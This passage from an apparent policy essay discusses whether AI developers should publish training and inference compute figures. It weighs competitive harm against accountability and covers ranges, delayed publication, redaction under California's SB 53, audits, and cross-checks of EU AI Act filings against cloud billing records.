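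The paper also argued that asking about inference went beyond the AI Act, which "only concerns compute used in model development". That is a fair reading of Annex XI's wording on training resources, but the annex also lists the model's energy consumption, without limiting this to training, and a model that millions of people use consumes a lot of energy after release. The final form kept the inference field but dropped the question about how a model's architecture departs from the standard one, which the paper had also proposed changing.

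How much a competitor could learn depends on which numbers it can combine. A training total alone reveals fairly little about how a model was built. A model with 50 billion active parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens and one with 200 billion trained on 8.3 trillion both take about 10^25 FLOP. A competitor that also had the inference row of the EU form could tell the two apart, estimate what each answer costs to produce, and judge how far it could undercut the price. The lobbyists' worry about that row was therefore reasonable, at least if the number were to be published. Sharing it with an official who must keep it secret is less risky, though it could still be leaked or hacked. The European Commission (2025) requires recipients of the form to protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

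A compute figure is also more sensitive if a company files it before training, because it reveals the company's plans. If a rival learned in January that OpenAI had reserved chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP, it could order more chips or hurry its own model. The same figure in a report a year later would be much less useful to the rival.

The objection that a figure on its own is misleading is also well founded. Although DeepSeek stated what its cost figure for V3 left out, Casper and colleagues still used it as an example of a misleading count. A developer that publishes a total may have to spend months explaining it, which it could avoid by publishing nothing. But a breakdown by activity would correct the misunderstanding, and without a published figure people have to rely on outside estimates, which can be even more misleading.

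### The case for publication

The Foundation Model Transparency Index warned in 2023 that leading AI models could become as opaque and as hard to hold to account as social media platforms. Casper and colleagues want itemised accounts mainly to expose manipulated totals. Ríos and colleagues want developers to disclose hardware partly to help explain differences in test results.

Publishing a compute figure also lets more people check it. An official at the AI Office might not have time to examine a figure the office receives. If the figure is public, rivals, former employees and academics can compare it with what they know about the company's chips. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Public figures would let outsiders judge whether regulators had chosen the right providers.

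OpenAI's release of its log-perplexity scores weakens the claim that competition requires complete silence about pretraining. The company published results for a series of base models and the range it expects from future ones, information that surely interests competitors. But the release doesn't show that OpenAI could publish its training compute without competitive harm. A rival that has the scores needs only the compute figure to calculate OpenAI's efficiency, so publishing the scores makes that figure more sensitive.

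This argument is weak for old models. OpenAI has now published GPT-4's log-perplexity but not its training compute, although GPT-4 finished training in 2022. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, a competitor in 2026 could match that base model with about 1/80 of the compute, and knowing how efficiently OpenAI worked four years earlier would hardly help it.

Developers of downloadable models publish far more, but this is weaker evidence against confidentiality than it seems. Anyone can count the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, so Meta revealed only the number of training tokens when it published its training total. A closed developer would reveal more. DeepSeek is a better counterexample because it also published a day's worth of inference data, including the number of chips and tokens, which is close to what the lobbyists called a trade secret. Microsoft AI published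 the chips, training time and log-perplexity for MAI-Base-2, enough for a rough estimate of its efficiency. Companies that are trying to catch up may gain customers and recruits by showing how efficient they are, while a leader has more to lose. These disclosures therefore show that a company can publish its compute and stay in business, but not that the harm would be the same for OpenAI or Anthropic.

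### Ranges and delayed publication

A developer could publish its training compute as a range, for example 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Readers could then see which legal thresholds a model had passed and when a company's models were growing, but competitors couldn't calculate its efficiency closely. Readers couldn't rank two models in the same range, and a developer just above a boundary would have a reason to choose a counting rule that put its figure below. A range would also be no easier to verify than an exact figure, since both come from the same records.

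Ranges may suit inference better. A company can move chips between customers, research and staff within hours, so an exact split would soon be out of date. If a company reported that internal use took 10% to 20% of its inference compute in one quarter and 40% to 50% in the next, readers would still see a large shift. Quarterly ranges would hide brief surges, such as a week when most of the chips went to the company's own AI researchers.

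Delaying publication protects a developer's plans and methods while they are most valuable. If OpenAI published the compute of each model a year after release, Epoch AI could check its estimates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 and improve later ones. But the figures would arrive too late for anyone deciding how carefully to test a new model, because its developer would probably have replaced it by then. Delaying the disclosure of test budgets makes little sense, because a token limit reveals almost nothing about how a model was made and readers need it when they read the score.

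California's SB 53 offers another model by letting developers remove trade secrets from the documents it requires. A developer that does so must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years. If the law also required developers to report compute, readers would at least know that a redacted figure existed, and the state could seek it later.

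### Confidential filing and audits

An official who receives the EU form can check some of its numbers against each other. The form's own examples, which were surely not meant to describe one model, show how. They give 400,000 chip-days on A100s, 200,000 on H100s and a training total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At full 16-bit speed, those chips would perform

(4 × 10^5 × 86,400 × 312 × 10^12) + (2 × 10^5 × 86,400 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

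The reported total would require 86% utilisation, which is far too high for a large run, so the official would have good reason to question it. At a more ordinary 35%, the same chips would have done 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold. But developers report chip-days on the form to only one significant figure, so an honest entry could be off by a quarter in either direction.

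This check detects careless errors better than deliberate ones, because a provider that wanted to hide half of a training run could leave the same half out of both entries.

An auditor with access to the company's systems could confirm the FLOP for a particular training run from logs that record how many tokens the model processed and on which chips. The auditor could also confirm the budget for a particular safety test from logs that record how many attempts the model made and where each one stopped. The auditor could then publish a short statement without the underlying details. McCaslin and colleagues suggest much the same for sensitive parts of biology tests.

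Auditors would still struggle with undisclosed work, such as a run on a cluster that the company did not mention, and with disputed categories, such as whether a rejected model was a failed experiment. Good auditors may also be hard to find. The lobbying paper argued against compulsory outside assessment of risks partly because few people were qualified to do it. That objection applies less to compute, because reconciling chip-hours is closer to ordinary accounting.

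An auditor would have to work out inference use by subtraction. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, which is 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Training logs account for 25 million. The auditor estimates from the tokens billed to customers that serving them took 30 million. That leaves 17 million for internal use, safety tests, small experiments and idle time. If the estimate for customers is wrong by 20%, the remainder could be anywhere from 11 million to 23 million. The auditor could then refute a claim that staff used 30 million chip-hours, but could not tell 5 million from 10 million. To do that, the auditor would need the labels that the company writes and its software attaches to each job.

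### Checks against cloud providers' records

Many developers rent their chips, so another company has a record of what they used. The cloud provider knows the type and number of chips and the hours it billed. It can also measure the chips' power draw and the traffic between them. It usually doesn't know what the customer is computing, and customers with trade secrets don't want it to know.

Billing records limit how much compute a developer can claim to have used. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model, and its provider billed it for 10 million H100-hours. At full 16-bit speed, those hours could yield 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the report implies 25% utilisation, which is believable because Microsoft AI reported about 20% for its own run. But at 35% utilisation, the true total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have had to notify the Commission. The records can't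 show which utilisation figure is right. They would, however, expose a developer that reported only 10^24 FLOP, because it would have to explain what the chips did for the rest of the time.

The developer could answer that the machines were doing inference, and the provider would find this hard to disprove, because a model that generates attempts for reinforcement learning does the same kind of arithmetic as a model that answers customers. One difference is that the machines generating attempts regularly receive updated parameters from the machines that train the model. A provider might notice this in the network traffic, but only if it looked and both groups of machines were in its data centres.

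When a developer rents compute from several providers, no single provider has records of all of it. Anthropic has used chips from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, and cloud companies also serve its models to their own customers. Someone would have to combine all these records and remove the overlaps. Google and Meta own much of their hardware, so for them the cloud provider and the developer are the same company, and the closest independent records are those of chip makers and electricity suppliers. Those records can be used to confirm the size of a data centre, but not to tell whether it was training a new model or running copies of an old one.
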